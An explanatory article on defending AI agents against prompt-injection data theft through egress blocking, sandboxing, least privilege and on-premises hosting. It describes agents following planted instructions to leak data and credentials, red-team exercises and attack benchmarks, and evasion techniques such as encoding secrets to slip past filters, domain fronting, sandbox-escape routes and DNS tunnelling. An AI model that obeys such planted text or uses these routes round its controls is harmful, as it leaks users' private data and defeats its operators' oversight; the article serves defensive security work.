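# Network isolation and on-premises deployment against prompt-injection data theft from AI agents

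## How a planted instruction turns into a data leak

Network isolation and on-premises deployment are ways to protect private data from an AI agent that an attacker has steered. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output triggers actions such as reading files, running code or sending messages. Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, e-mails and documents from other companies, comes from strangers, who can write instructions into it that the model may follow. Security researchers call such text prompt injection. It makes exfiltration possible, which is the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it.

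Developers train their models to ignore planted instructions, and the training has become good, but isolation assumes it will sometimes fail. To keep data from leaving when it does, organisations use rules that block egress (traffic leaving a machine or network), run the model on hardware they control (on-premises inference) so that prompts do not go to an outside provider, and limit what the agent's credentials can access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes the aim as capping the blast radius, the most damage a compromised agent could do with the access it has.

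### From a supplier's proposal to an attacker's server

Suppose an employee in a manufacturer's purchasing department gives an AI assistant a supplier's proposal and asks for a one-page summary. The assistant can fetch web pages and open files on the company's shared drive, which holds the rival bids for the same contract. The proposal contains a paragraph, in white type on a white page, that instructs any AI system reading the document to look up the competing bids and send them to a certain web address.

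*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which the assistant works. The model receives standing instructions from the developer and a request from the employee. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Other software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, and the loop starts again. Separators in the context mark which words came from the developer, the employee and the proposal, but the model processes them all as one sequence, so it can treat a paragraph in the proposal as a request from the employee. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in content that the agent reads rather than in the user's own prompt, as it would in a direct injection.

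The leak takes four steps. First, the planted text has to enter the context. This happens when the employee asks for the summary, because software that extracts text from a document picks up white letters along with black ones. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) also describes instructions hidden in images, in audio, and in characters that models interpret but applications do not display.

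The attack next depends on the model following the planted paragraph. The model may instead summarise the proposal and ignore the paragraph, or warn the employee. If it complies, it writes a tool call that searches the shared drive for the bids. The drive accepts the assistant's valid login and returns the files, which are now in the same context as the attacker's address.

Finally, something has to carry the data out, because the model itself only produces text. In the example, the model uses the fetch tool to request a page whose address ends in the bid figures, and the attacker's server logs that address. The server doesn't need to send anything back. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term prompt injection, notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that any web request can carry data out, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. So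 even without the fetch tool, the finished summary could include a link containing the figures.

| Step | In the example | Isolation control that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | White text in the proposal reaches the model's context | None |
| Following | The model takes the paragraph as part of its task | None (training and filters work here) |
| Reading | The assistant opens the rival bids with a valid login | Limited credentials |
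| Sending | The fetch tool requests the attacker's address | Closed egress |

Limiting credentials means least privilege, which is giving a program only the access its task needs. An agent summarizing one document needs access only to that document. Closing egress usually means default-deny egress, a rule that blocks all outbound traffic except what someone has permitted. A request to the attacker's address then fails even if the model follows the planted instruction.

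Private hosting is missing from the table because it acts directly on none of the four steps. It closes a separate path that needs no injection. When an outside company runs the model, every call sends the context, including rival bids, to that company's servers. A manufacturer that runs the model on its own premises could still lose the bids through the fetch tool. Private hosting does help indirectly with the sending step, because an agent with an on-premises model needs no standing connection to a provider, so the network rules can be stricter.

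### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison calls the dangerous combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The purchasing assistant has all three. If it could not access the bids, did not read the proposal, or had no network access, the planted paragraph would not cause a data leak.

The chain also works on real products. Willison describes how the security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in 2025. The researchers put instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as an integration guide. Gemini, the model behind the tool, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and a second agent, which controlled a browser, then sent them to a malicious site. Willison lists more than a dozen similar findings between 2023 and mid-2025, against products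 from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, and he notes that they usually did so by locking down the route the data took out. They could have retrained the model or filtered its input instead, so their choice supports the case for isolation.

Users who assemble their own tools get no such fix. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages people to mix tools from different makers, and a single tool can provide all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is the MCP connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service. An agent using it could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, and could also open private code and publish it in a proposed change.

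Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. An agent may have at most two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent must not run on its own, and a person or another reliable check has to approve its actions. Property C is wider than Willison's third capability because "changes state" also covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting files or paying an invoice.

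Meta illustrates the rule with an e-mail assistant that a spam message tricks into forwarding the user's inbox. An agent limited to B and C reads only mail from trusted senders, so the spam never enters its context. An agent limited to A and C reads the spam but has no access to a sensitive inbox. An agent limited to A and B reads all mail but can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For the purchasing assistant, the choice depends on the task. Summarizing the proposal requires no company files, so A and C are enough. Comparing it with the rival bids requires A and B, so the assistant's network access has to be cut off. The assistant can't be limited to trusted authors, because both tasks require reading the untrusted supplier's text.

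Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. It must not regain that ability during the session, because any planted text it read while browsing is still in its context.

The rule looks weakest in its reliance on human approval and its application to one session at a time. Anthropic's telemetry from Claude Code, its programming agent, showed users approving roughly 93% of permission prompts, and the company found that people pay less attention the more prompts they see. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Agents also increasingly keep notes from one session to the next, and Anthropic warns that an injection that gets into those notes reloads each time the agent starts. An assistant that read a poisoned proposal on Monday could therefore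 carry the instruction into a Tuesday session that has B and C but is classed as having no untrusted input.

### The confused deputy

At the reading step, the assistant becomes what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program that misuses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority has tricked it. The supplier cannot open the shared drive, but the assistant can, and it does so on the supplier's behalf while apparently working for the employee. The drive's own checks work correctly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

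In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C doubts that the confused deputy problem can ever be cured in language models as it can in ordinary software. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the field's contents to the database in a form that it can never treat as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, because it processes all its input the same way, by predicting the next token (a small piece of text). He calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

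One rule of thumb, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. While the assistant reads the supplier's proposal, it should have no more access than the supplier has. That would stop the leak in the example, but it would also stop the employee from asking how the proposal compares with the other bids. Such a loss of usefulness is typical. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency. Several had looked good in earlier tests because those tests contained few tasks in which an agent must act on what it reads. Defences that suppress outside text do the most harm on those tasks.

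### Why a well-trained model is not enough

The case for relying on the model has become much stronger. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers tests of Claude Opus 5 that Anthropic published in July 2026. No attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each and the company's strongest safeguards on. With the safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. But if the 1,290 attempts were independent, a true success rate of about 0.23% would still produce zero successes one time in twenty.

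Small success rates matter because planted text is easy to copy. In May 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, on a benchmark built by Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in attacking AI systems. The attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was roughly 0.1% on single attempts and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from each failure. If attackers send out 10,000 poisoned documents and one agent reads each document once, the expected number of successes at the single-attempt rate is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

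Expecting ten successes in 10,000 attempts requires only an average success rate of 0.1%. The usual calculation of the chance of at least one success also assumes that attempts are independent, which gives 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. That assumption is doubtful. The Decoder reported that on a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would have been about 38% and 99%. Evidently some targets resist however often the attacker tries, while others fail early. If an attacker sends ten thousand copies of one document to users of one product, nearly all may therefore fail, or many may succeed once somebody finds a wording that works. The average is still ten, but an organisation should not assume that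 successes will come at a steady rate.

The 0.1% rate could overstate or understate the risk of a leak. A success on the benchmark leads to a leak only if the agent also holds data worth stealing and has a way to send it. But the rate is for one maker's model. In Anthropic's July comparison, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, which would turn ten expected successes into 310.

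A more serious problem is that benchmarks measure past attacks. In July, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 on programming tasks. In September, Anthropic reported that a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against the same model. The two tests were set up differently. In September, a safety classifier passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8 to answer, but attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic was releasing at the time, had an attack success rate of 0.1% on single attempts at the fixed benchmark and 56.87% against the stronger attacker. Probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, reduced the second rate to 12.80%.

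Anthropic reasonably calls this threat model highly permissive. Shade trained on the same forty scenarios it was tested on and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker rarely knows the target's set-up and risks detection with every try. All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the older fallback model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Users can still be exposed, because the fallback model may answer their requests. The 56.87% figure is a poor forecast of everyday losses, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.1% as a fixed property of the model.

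Direct injection defeats the model layer more simply. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and post them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model had no planted text to distrust, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped the leak, with an egress rule to block the post and a file boundary to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

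### Four attackers

Each isolation control suits some adversaries and does nothing about others, so it helps to say who is attacking.

The attacker in the supplier's proposal is an outsider who plants content and waits. This attack can reach many people with little effort, because one poisoned resource can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, as Brodt and colleagues observe. Anthropic's September report gives the example of a single e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes, which reaches every agent that summarises one of them. An outsider may also work through a person, as in the February exercise. Closed egress and limited credentials both help against an outsider, but private hosting does not.

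An outside provider, or anyone who breaches it, does not need to trick the model to get an agent's prompts, because they stay on the provider's machines until it deletes them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention period for its Mythos models, so an intruder there might find a month of a customer's prompts. Egress rules cannot prevent this, since the agent must be able to reach the provider to work. Running the model in-house removes this exposure.

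An insider already has an account on the private network and may need nothing from outside it.

The compromised software supplier, unlike the company that wrote the proposal, makes a tool that the agent uses, and someone has broken into the supplier or bought it. Anthropic distinguishes locally installed tools, whose code a customer can read and which the customer can keep at a fixed version, from remote tools, which can change their behaviour at any time after the customer approves them. A remote translation service might work correctly for a year, then start returning planted instructions with its translations or keeping copies of what it translates. The egress rules will let that traffic through because the service is on the allowlist, the list of destinations that outbound traffic may reach. Anthropic advises treating remote tools from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and running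 them on fake data first.

### What strangers have planted so far

Of the four, the outsider leaves the most public traces, and in April 2026 Google reported on a search for them. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each, for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of the matches were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge whether each passage belonged to its page or was suspiciously out of place, then checked the remainder by hand.

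Most of the remaining cases were petty. Some site owners told AI readers to change their tone of voice as a joke. Others asked for particular points to appear in summaries, promoted their own business over competitors, or tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that streams endless text. A few pages carried commands to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Attempts at data theft were few and crude, and one appeared to be a website author's experiment. Google did not find attackers making significant use of the exfiltration prompts that security researchers published in 2025.

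Malicious cases nonetheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That increase reflects a small number of theft attempts, but Google expects such attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more useful targets and attackers automate their own work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* discusses Google's study alongside one that the security firm Forcepoint released the same week, which also presented evidence of real attacks.

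Google acknowledges that its method misses most social media, pages behind a login, and any wording that its search phrases did not anticipate. It also misses private correspondence, which matters more for a company with an assistant like the one in the purchasing department. An attacker who wanted one manufacturer's bids would send the proposal by e-mail, and no web archive would hold a copy.

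## Blocking outbound connections

The manufacturer can't expect anyone to have spotted the supplier's e-mail before it arrives, but it can control where its purchasing assistant sends data.

### From no network to open access

The strictest form of egress control gives the agent no network connection. A looser design sends the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that receives each outgoing request and forwards it only if the destination is on an allowlist. An agent with neither restriction can contact any address on the internet.

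Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, can run in any of these ways. In its cloud version, each task runs on OpenAI's machines in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. A set-up script with full internet access first downloads the software libraries the project needs. The agent then starts work, by default without an internet connection. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the system also removes the customer's secrets, such as access tokens, before the agent starts. No model runs during set-up, so an instruction planted in a downloaded library cannot influence the agent until the connection and the secrets are gone.

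A customer who wants the agent online can start from an empty allowlist, use a preset list of about 70 domains that developers commonly need, or open the whole internet. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* also describes a limit on HTTP methods (types of web request) that allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch data, but blocks POST and the other methods that send or change it. In OpenAI's example attack, a bug report includes instructions for the agent to run a command that uses POST to send the project's latest commit (a saved change to the code) to an outside site. Banning POST would stop that command but not the leak of the supplier's rival bids, because the assistant put the figures in the address of an ordinary GET request.

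When Codex runs on a developer's own computer, its commands also have no network access by default. Filtered access requires two settings, one that gives commands a connection and one that sends their traffic through a proxy with destination rules. If a developer turns on only the first, the agent has open network access.

Organisations that run agents on their own servers can apply the same idea to a whole cluster of machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), blocks all traffic in both directions by default. It then allows connections to the cluster's name-lookup service, a gateway that handles tool calls, and a short list of outside hosts, typically the one that serves the model. The rules have to identify outside hosts by name because their numeric addresses keep changing. The sandboxes in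 which agents run code usually get no outside access. If a task needs it, the request should go to an approval step and the traffic should pass through a proxy that inspects it.

A default-deny policy can still allow many destinations. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of programming agents on locked-down machines, uses an allowlist of 205 domains adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. A firewall rule rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that does not go through the proxy. Before the agent starts, automated probes try to bypass the block, for instance by connecting to a numeric address or an unusual port, and then check that permitted traffic still works. Any organisation could run similar tests, since a misconfigured rule may otherwise go unnoticed until an attack.

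### Enforcement outside the agent's reach

An egress rule gives little protection if the agent can edit it or start a program that ignores it. Checks inside the agent's own software, which read a command before it runs and refuse the dangerous ones, have this weakness. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack systems to test them), points out that such software cannot control what a command does once it has started another program. For example, an agent with permission to run a project's tests can write a test that opens a network connection, and the check reads only the harmless command that starts the tests.

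Lists of forbidden commands are unreliable for related reasons. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an experiment on 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. NVIDIA therefore recommends enforcing limits through the operating system, so that they apply to a process and everything it starts.

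Claude Code's sandbox allows outbound connections only through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and compares the name of the requested host with the user's lists. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in its own network namespace, a private set of network connections whose only exit leads to the proxy. On a Mac, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Most command-line tools find the proxy through environment variables. A hostile command could change these variables, but a program that ignores them has no other route out, so its connection fails even if the destination is on the allowlist.

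The allowlist starts empty. In normal interactive use, a command that needs a new host prompts the user for approval, which lasts for the rest of the session. NVIDIA considers approvals that carry over inadequate and wants a person to approve each connection. But that would show many more prompts to users who already accept 93% of them. Anthropic's stricter setting, which refuses unlisted hosts without asking, is a better solution.

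The sandbox's own documentation lists several ways in which a command can end up outside it:

- The sandbox is off until a user or administrator turns it on.
- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless someone has told it to stop instead.
- When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier decides, and in the mode that skips permission checks the retry runs without a prompt.
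- A standing rule that approves a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. A user who has pre-approved curl, a common tool for making web requests, has therefore pre-approved curl without the proxy.

Administrators can close these gaps with central settings. The retry matters most for prompt injection, because a model that follows planted text can write the request for an exception. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, originally allowed no such exception, because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and no process outside could let a command out. But the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. Anthropic judged the loss of security to be minimal, since the virtual machine still limits which files and hosts that code can reach.

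An agent can also escape the sandbox by writing a file that another program later runs. Programming tools read configuration files when they start, and these may contain hooks, which are commands that run automatically on certain events, often outside the sandbox. NVIDIA says the operating system should block the agent from writing to such files anywhere, with no option for the user to approve an exception. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own settings, hooks and command-line start-up files, even in folders the agent can otherwise change. But if a user turns off the sandbox's file limits and keeps its network limits, a command could rewrite the settings to give itself wider network access on the next run. Blocking outbound connections therefore depends on limiting which files the agent can write.

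### What the proxy can and cannot read

Almost all web traffic uses TLS, the encryption used by https addresses. When a program opens a TLS connection through a proxy, it gives the proxy the host's name, and the proxy can accept or refuse the connection on that basis. The rest of the exchange is encrypted between the program and the host, so the proxy cannot read which page the program requests, which account it uses or what it sends. If the allowlist contains github.com, the agent can reach every account on GitHub, including an attacker's.

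The program also supplies the name that the proxy checks, and that name may be false. In domain fronting, a program gives a permitted name in the readable part of the connection and a different one inside the encrypted part. If the same hosting network serves both sites, it may deliver the request to the hidden one. Docker, whose own sandboxes filter traffic by domain, calls this problem inherent to proxying HTTPS. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy that also compares the name it receives with the name in the opening message of the encrypted connection. This catches a program that gives the proxy one name and the server another, but it can't detect a different name inside the encryption. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy controls where a connection goes but not what it carries.

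To read more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It impersonates the destination using its own certificate, reads the request, and then opens a second encrypted connection to the real host. Programs reject certificates from issuers they don't trust, so the organisation must first install its own certificate authority as a trusted issuer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this in the sandboxes where a developer's agents run. The team had to install the authority in the operating system and in the separate certificate stores that particular programming languages use, then configure the common package managers to accept it.

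A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply much finer rules. It can permit one project's pages on a site and refuse the rest, allow GET but not POST, or reject a request that carries someone else's access key. Decryption also makes the proxy a sensitive target, since every password that passes through it is readable there. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt by default. An experimental setting turns on decryption to keep credentials away from the agent. Commands contain a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value before sending the request. Anthropic says this setting adds no content filtering and advises users who need protection against domain fronting to supply their own inspecting proxy.

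### Everything that can send data

The supplier's planted paragraph made the purchasing assistant use its fetch tool rather than run a shell command. In Claude Code, the built-in fetch tool runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit it. A company could switch on the sandbox, leave the list empty, and still have the bids stolen if the fetch tool's own permission rules allow the request. However, a rule that allows the fetch tool to visit a domain also opens that domain to sandboxed commands.

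Tool servers, the programs that connect a model to other services through MCP, are another route by which data can leave. Claude Code starts local ones outside the sandbox with the user's full access. GitHub similarly warns that the firewall for Copilot, its programming agent, covers processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, but not MCP servers or the steps that prepare its environment. The firewall therefore can't block web requests that a tool server makes on an attacker's instructions.

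Model providers run some tools, such as web search, page fetching and code execution, on their own servers. Houlamy and colleagues note that traffic from these tools never passes through the customer's proxy. They address this with a relay, a small program between the agent and the provider. The relay adds the provider's access key to each request, so the agent never holds the key. By default, it forwards only requests for the model's output, so calls to hosted search, code execution and file storage fail.

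Codex has a separate setting for web search, so turning off the network for commands does not turn off search. The default is cached search, which returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, so an attacker's server receives no request when the agent searches. The setting changes to live search if the user gives Codex full access to the machine.

The call to the model is another way out, and an allowlist has to leave it open if the provider is an outside company.

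Finally, the program that displays the agent's answer can also send data. If the answer contains an image whose address ends in the bid figures, the employee's browser may request that image as soon as the answer appears. A firewall around the agent does not stop this request, because it comes from the employee's computer, which normally has open access to the web. Willison's list of incidents includes many leaks of this kind.

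| Component | Where its traffic starts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Inside the sandbox | The sandbox's proxy and allowlist |
| Built-in fetch tool | The agent program, often outside the sandbox | The agent program's permission rules |
| Local tool servers and hooks | The user's machine | A boundary around the whole agent program |
| Remote tool servers | The tool supplier's machines | The choice of which tools to connect and what they receive |
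| Provider's search, fetch and code tools | The provider's machines | The provider's settings, or a relay that refuses such calls |
| Model call | The agent program | Running the model privately |
| Display of the answer | The user's browser or chat program | That program's rules on images and links |

An organisation can apply the same egress limits to an agent's fetch tool, hooks and local tool servers by running the entire agent program in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic suggests this for Claude Code. The provider's tools, remote tool servers and the user's browser still run outside the container and need separate settings.

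### A leak that the answer does not show

Few researchers have tested egress control directly. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey of security research on programming agents, only one is mainly about it. The most direct measurements come from *Silent Egress* (2026), in which Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay attacked an assistant that automatically loads a preview of any web page the user mentions.

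In every run, the user asked the assistant to summarise a page. The researchers put a secret in the model's context and planted an instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The instruction told the model to verify its connection by requesting an address that contained the secret, either whole or in four pieces. The assistant loaded the page directly or reached it through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The model was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run locally.

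Data reached the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of these successful attacks, the final answer contained no sign of the leak, so a filter or reviewer checking only answers would have missed nearly all of them. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the attacker's server. These results are a good reason to log outbound requests even where an organisation does not block them.

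Splitting the secret made the attack harder to spot but less reliable. The average success rate across combinations was 99% when the model sent the secret whole and 77% when it sent the secret in pieces. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 97% of runs with a whole secret and 26% of runs with a split one. A run counts as a success as soon as any request arrives, so some of the split secrets may not have arrived in full.

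Lan and colleagues then tested defences against one attack, an instruction in the page body asking for the whole secret, with 30 runs each. Without a defence, every attack succeeded. With a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) telling the model never to follow instructions from web content, 67% still succeeded. Marking the page as untrusted with special tags made no difference, and 57% succeeded with both measures together. With a domain allowlist, the model still attempted the leak in every run, but no attempt succeeded.

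The sample size hardly matters here, because the allowlist was a fixed comparison between the requested host and four permitted names, and the attacker's domain, evil-collector.net, was not one of them. Normally, zero successes in 30 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The experiment shows that a working filter blocks what it is built to block, but gives little evidence about an attacker who looks for a gap in it. Lan and colleagues warn that real attackers can use compromised legitimate sites or redirects on trusted ones. They also did not test DNS, the system of name lookups, which can carry data out even when the proxy refuses every web request.

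The 88% figure is a poor guide to current agents. The model is small and dates from 2024, the secret was already in its context, and its system prompt contained little more than the format for calling tools. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, including planted ones. The Claude Opus 5 results suggest the opposite, since only 3.70% of browser attacks succeeded without extra safeguards.

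### Reading the content or checking the destination

Filters on outgoing traffic can check a request's contents or its destination. Many companies already check contents with data-loss-prevention software, which searches traffic for known secrets and suspicious patterns. This approach is appealing because employees and agents can keep using the whole web.

Rahman and Kim (2026) tested both types in *The Framing Gap*. Their agent held a made-up session token, which it was told to send only to one trusted host, and had to summarise a web page that the attacker controlled. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused all ten types of plainly worded attack, but it often complied when the page presented the same leak as routine data handling. When one version told the model to add the token to its output as an "integrity signature", it did so in every trial.

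Success depended heavily on the exact wording. Rahman and Kim rewrote the integrity-signature attack in five ways and tried each ten times, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An attacker who picks one of the five at random succeeds 52% of the time. The chance of at least one success rises to 82% with two different wordings and 96% with three. These figures come from only five hand-written pages, and inventing a new trick was much harder than rewording a known one, since 13 new ideas produced no leaks in 130 trials. Even so, the success rate of one fixed attack is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can reword it.

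The researchers next added a filter that searched the agent's outgoing requests for the token and blocked any that would send it to an untrusted host. The attacker then used the page to instruct the model to disguise the token. When the model wrote it backwards, it got through in every trial. Across six ways of writing the token, from plain text to hexadecimal code, the filter only reduced leaks from 56.7% to 50.0%. An improved filter decoded these disguises before searching and stopped all of them. The attacker then had the model use ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, and the token got through every time.

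Other work describes the same weakness. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which concerns deliberately sabotaged models, reports that defences missed data encoded inside ordinary-looking web requests. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) gives the example of a key hidden in the pattern of spaces in a text, which a secret scanner misses because the key does not appear in the words. Splitting a key into short pieces also defeats a scanner, because four characters on their own are not recognisable as part of a key.

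*Silent Egress* appears to contradict this, but it is weak evidence that filters can stop leaks by reading the content of requests. A filter for suspicious words and a filter for random-looking strings both reduced leaks to zero. However, the share of runs in which the model attempted a leak also fell, from 100% to 23% with the word filter and to zero with the other. A filter that acts when a request goes out should not change how often the model writes one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model rephrases its requests or avoids random-looking strings when the filters are on, but it's unclear how it would know about them.

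A check on the destination ignores everything the attacker can disguise. Suppose a request consists of a host h and a payload p, which is all the rest of it. A content filter blocks the request if p looks like a secret, so the attacker needs only one form of p that the filter doesn't recognise. An allowlist A blocks the request if h is not in A, and p plays no part in the decision. Each of the attacker's usual moves then fails:

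- Rewording the planted text makes the model more likely to write the request, but leaves h outside A.
- Encoding the secret changes only p.
- Splitting it produces several requests, each with its own small payload and the same h, and the allowlist blocks them all.

A filter that compares the full hostname exactly with a list of allowed hosts also blocks deceptive names. In some of Rahman and Kim's attacks, the page asked the model to send the token to api.internal.trusted.collector.example, a host that only sounds like the trusted one. GPT-4o did so in 70% of trials, and in one case described the address as "the trusted collector".

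This immunity holds only if all traffic passes the check, the name checked is the real destination, and no host on the list passes data on to an attacker. The list also blocks every legitimate site that is not on it, and Rahman and Kim did not measure how many real tasks can work under that restriction. Where the destinations must stay open, they favour taint tracking, in which software marks private data when it enters the context and blocks any output derived from it, in whatever form. This requires access to the agent's internal workings, which most commercial products do not give. Their other successful defence was to split the agent so that the part reading the page never held the secret.

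As with *Silent Egress*, the attack rates come from older models. The newest of the six models that Rahman and Kim tested date from 2024, and their agent took only one step. When they tried similar pages on the ChatGPT product, none of 48 valid trials leaked the token, although the test could not show which safeguard was responsible. The allowlist result does not become outdated in the same way, because no model is involved in deciding which connections to allow.

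### When the way out is closed

The phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, in which Claude Code leaked credentials in 24 of 25 runs, is a test case for blocking outbound connections. The e-mail looked like ordinary collaboration, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. The prompt remained a risk after the exercise because the team shared it on Slack, which some of the company's agents read. When somebody pointed this out, the team added a marker to the thread that would reveal whether any agent had picked the prompt up.

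Turning on Claude Code's sandbox with its current default settings might not have stopped the leak. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including credential files that the user has not explicitly protected. A request to an unlisted host normally prompts the user for approval, and that user would have been the employee who had just agreed to run the script. An organisation that wants to block these requests even when an employee has been deceived needs the setting that refuses them without asking, controlled centrally so that the employee cannot change it.

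Even when outbound connections are blocked, an attacker can still attack an agent by talking to it. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attacks by the company's red team on a range of agents, most of them connected to chat. Where an agent had open egress, the team could often make it connect directly to their own machines and then work on its computer themselves. Where egress was tightly restricted, they had to do everything by talking to the agent. This made their attacks slower and less reliable, because they had to keep the agent cooperative, get past filters on its output, and start again whenever it began to refuse.

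The NVIDIA team still got credentials out by leading agents, in small steps, to reveal secrets from their own environments in chat replies. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Many of the agents answered anyone on the internal network, so the team could read the replies, and no egress rule covered the chat. The supplier in the purchasing example never sees the summary that the assistant writes for the employee. Blocking outbound connections is therefore much more effective against the supplier, provided that the employee's screen doesn't load an image from the supplier's server.

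## Leaks through name lookups and filter faults

Blocking the purchasing assistant's web access may still leave the supplier a narrow way to receive the bids. Before a program can contact a website by name, it has to look up the site's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS). Many environments that block web requests still answer these lookups, and the name being looked up can contain data. Security engineers call this DNS tunnelling.

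### Why a blocked environment still resolves names

Programs usually send name lookups to a resolver, a server that belongs to the network's operator or a cloud provider. The resolver queries the servers for the name's ending, such as .com, and they direct it to the server that holds the domain's records. The domain's owner chooses that server and can run it.

Suppose the supplier owns supplier.example, and code running for the assistant looks up the address of bid-412000.supplier.example. The resolver forwards the lookup to the supplier's server, which logs the full name, including the bid figure. The site doesn't have to exist, and a firewall that blocks connections to it doesn't prevent the leak, because the figure leaves in the lookup. The supplier's server also writes the answer, so it can send short messages back to the code. Resolvers reuse recent answers, but this rarely stops the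 leak because a name that contains stolen data is nearly always new.

The assistant's code never contacts the supplier. It contacts only the resolver, which has internet access, so a rule that checks the code's own connections does not catch the leak. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, documents this gap in its own network. According to AWS's *Protect against advanced DNS threats with Amazon Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall*, lookups from a customer's private network go through AWS's resolver on a separate path from the ordinary route to the internet. AWS has also warned that its standard network filters do not apply to the lookups this resolver handles. A customer can therefore remove every route to the internet and still have lookups going out.

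Operators leave name lookups on because permitted traffic depends on them. An agent allowed to use one storage service has to look up that service's address, and the easiest setup is to give the agent a general-purpose resolver that answers for any name on the internet. The default-deny Kubernetes design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* makes an exception for the cluster's name-lookup service. Unless that service refuses outside names, an agent in the cluster can also leak data through lookups.

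A proxy can remove the need for the exception, because it looks names up itself and the agent needs no resolver. But if the proxy looks a name up before checking the allowlist, the name reaches the attacker's server even though the proxy then refuses the request.

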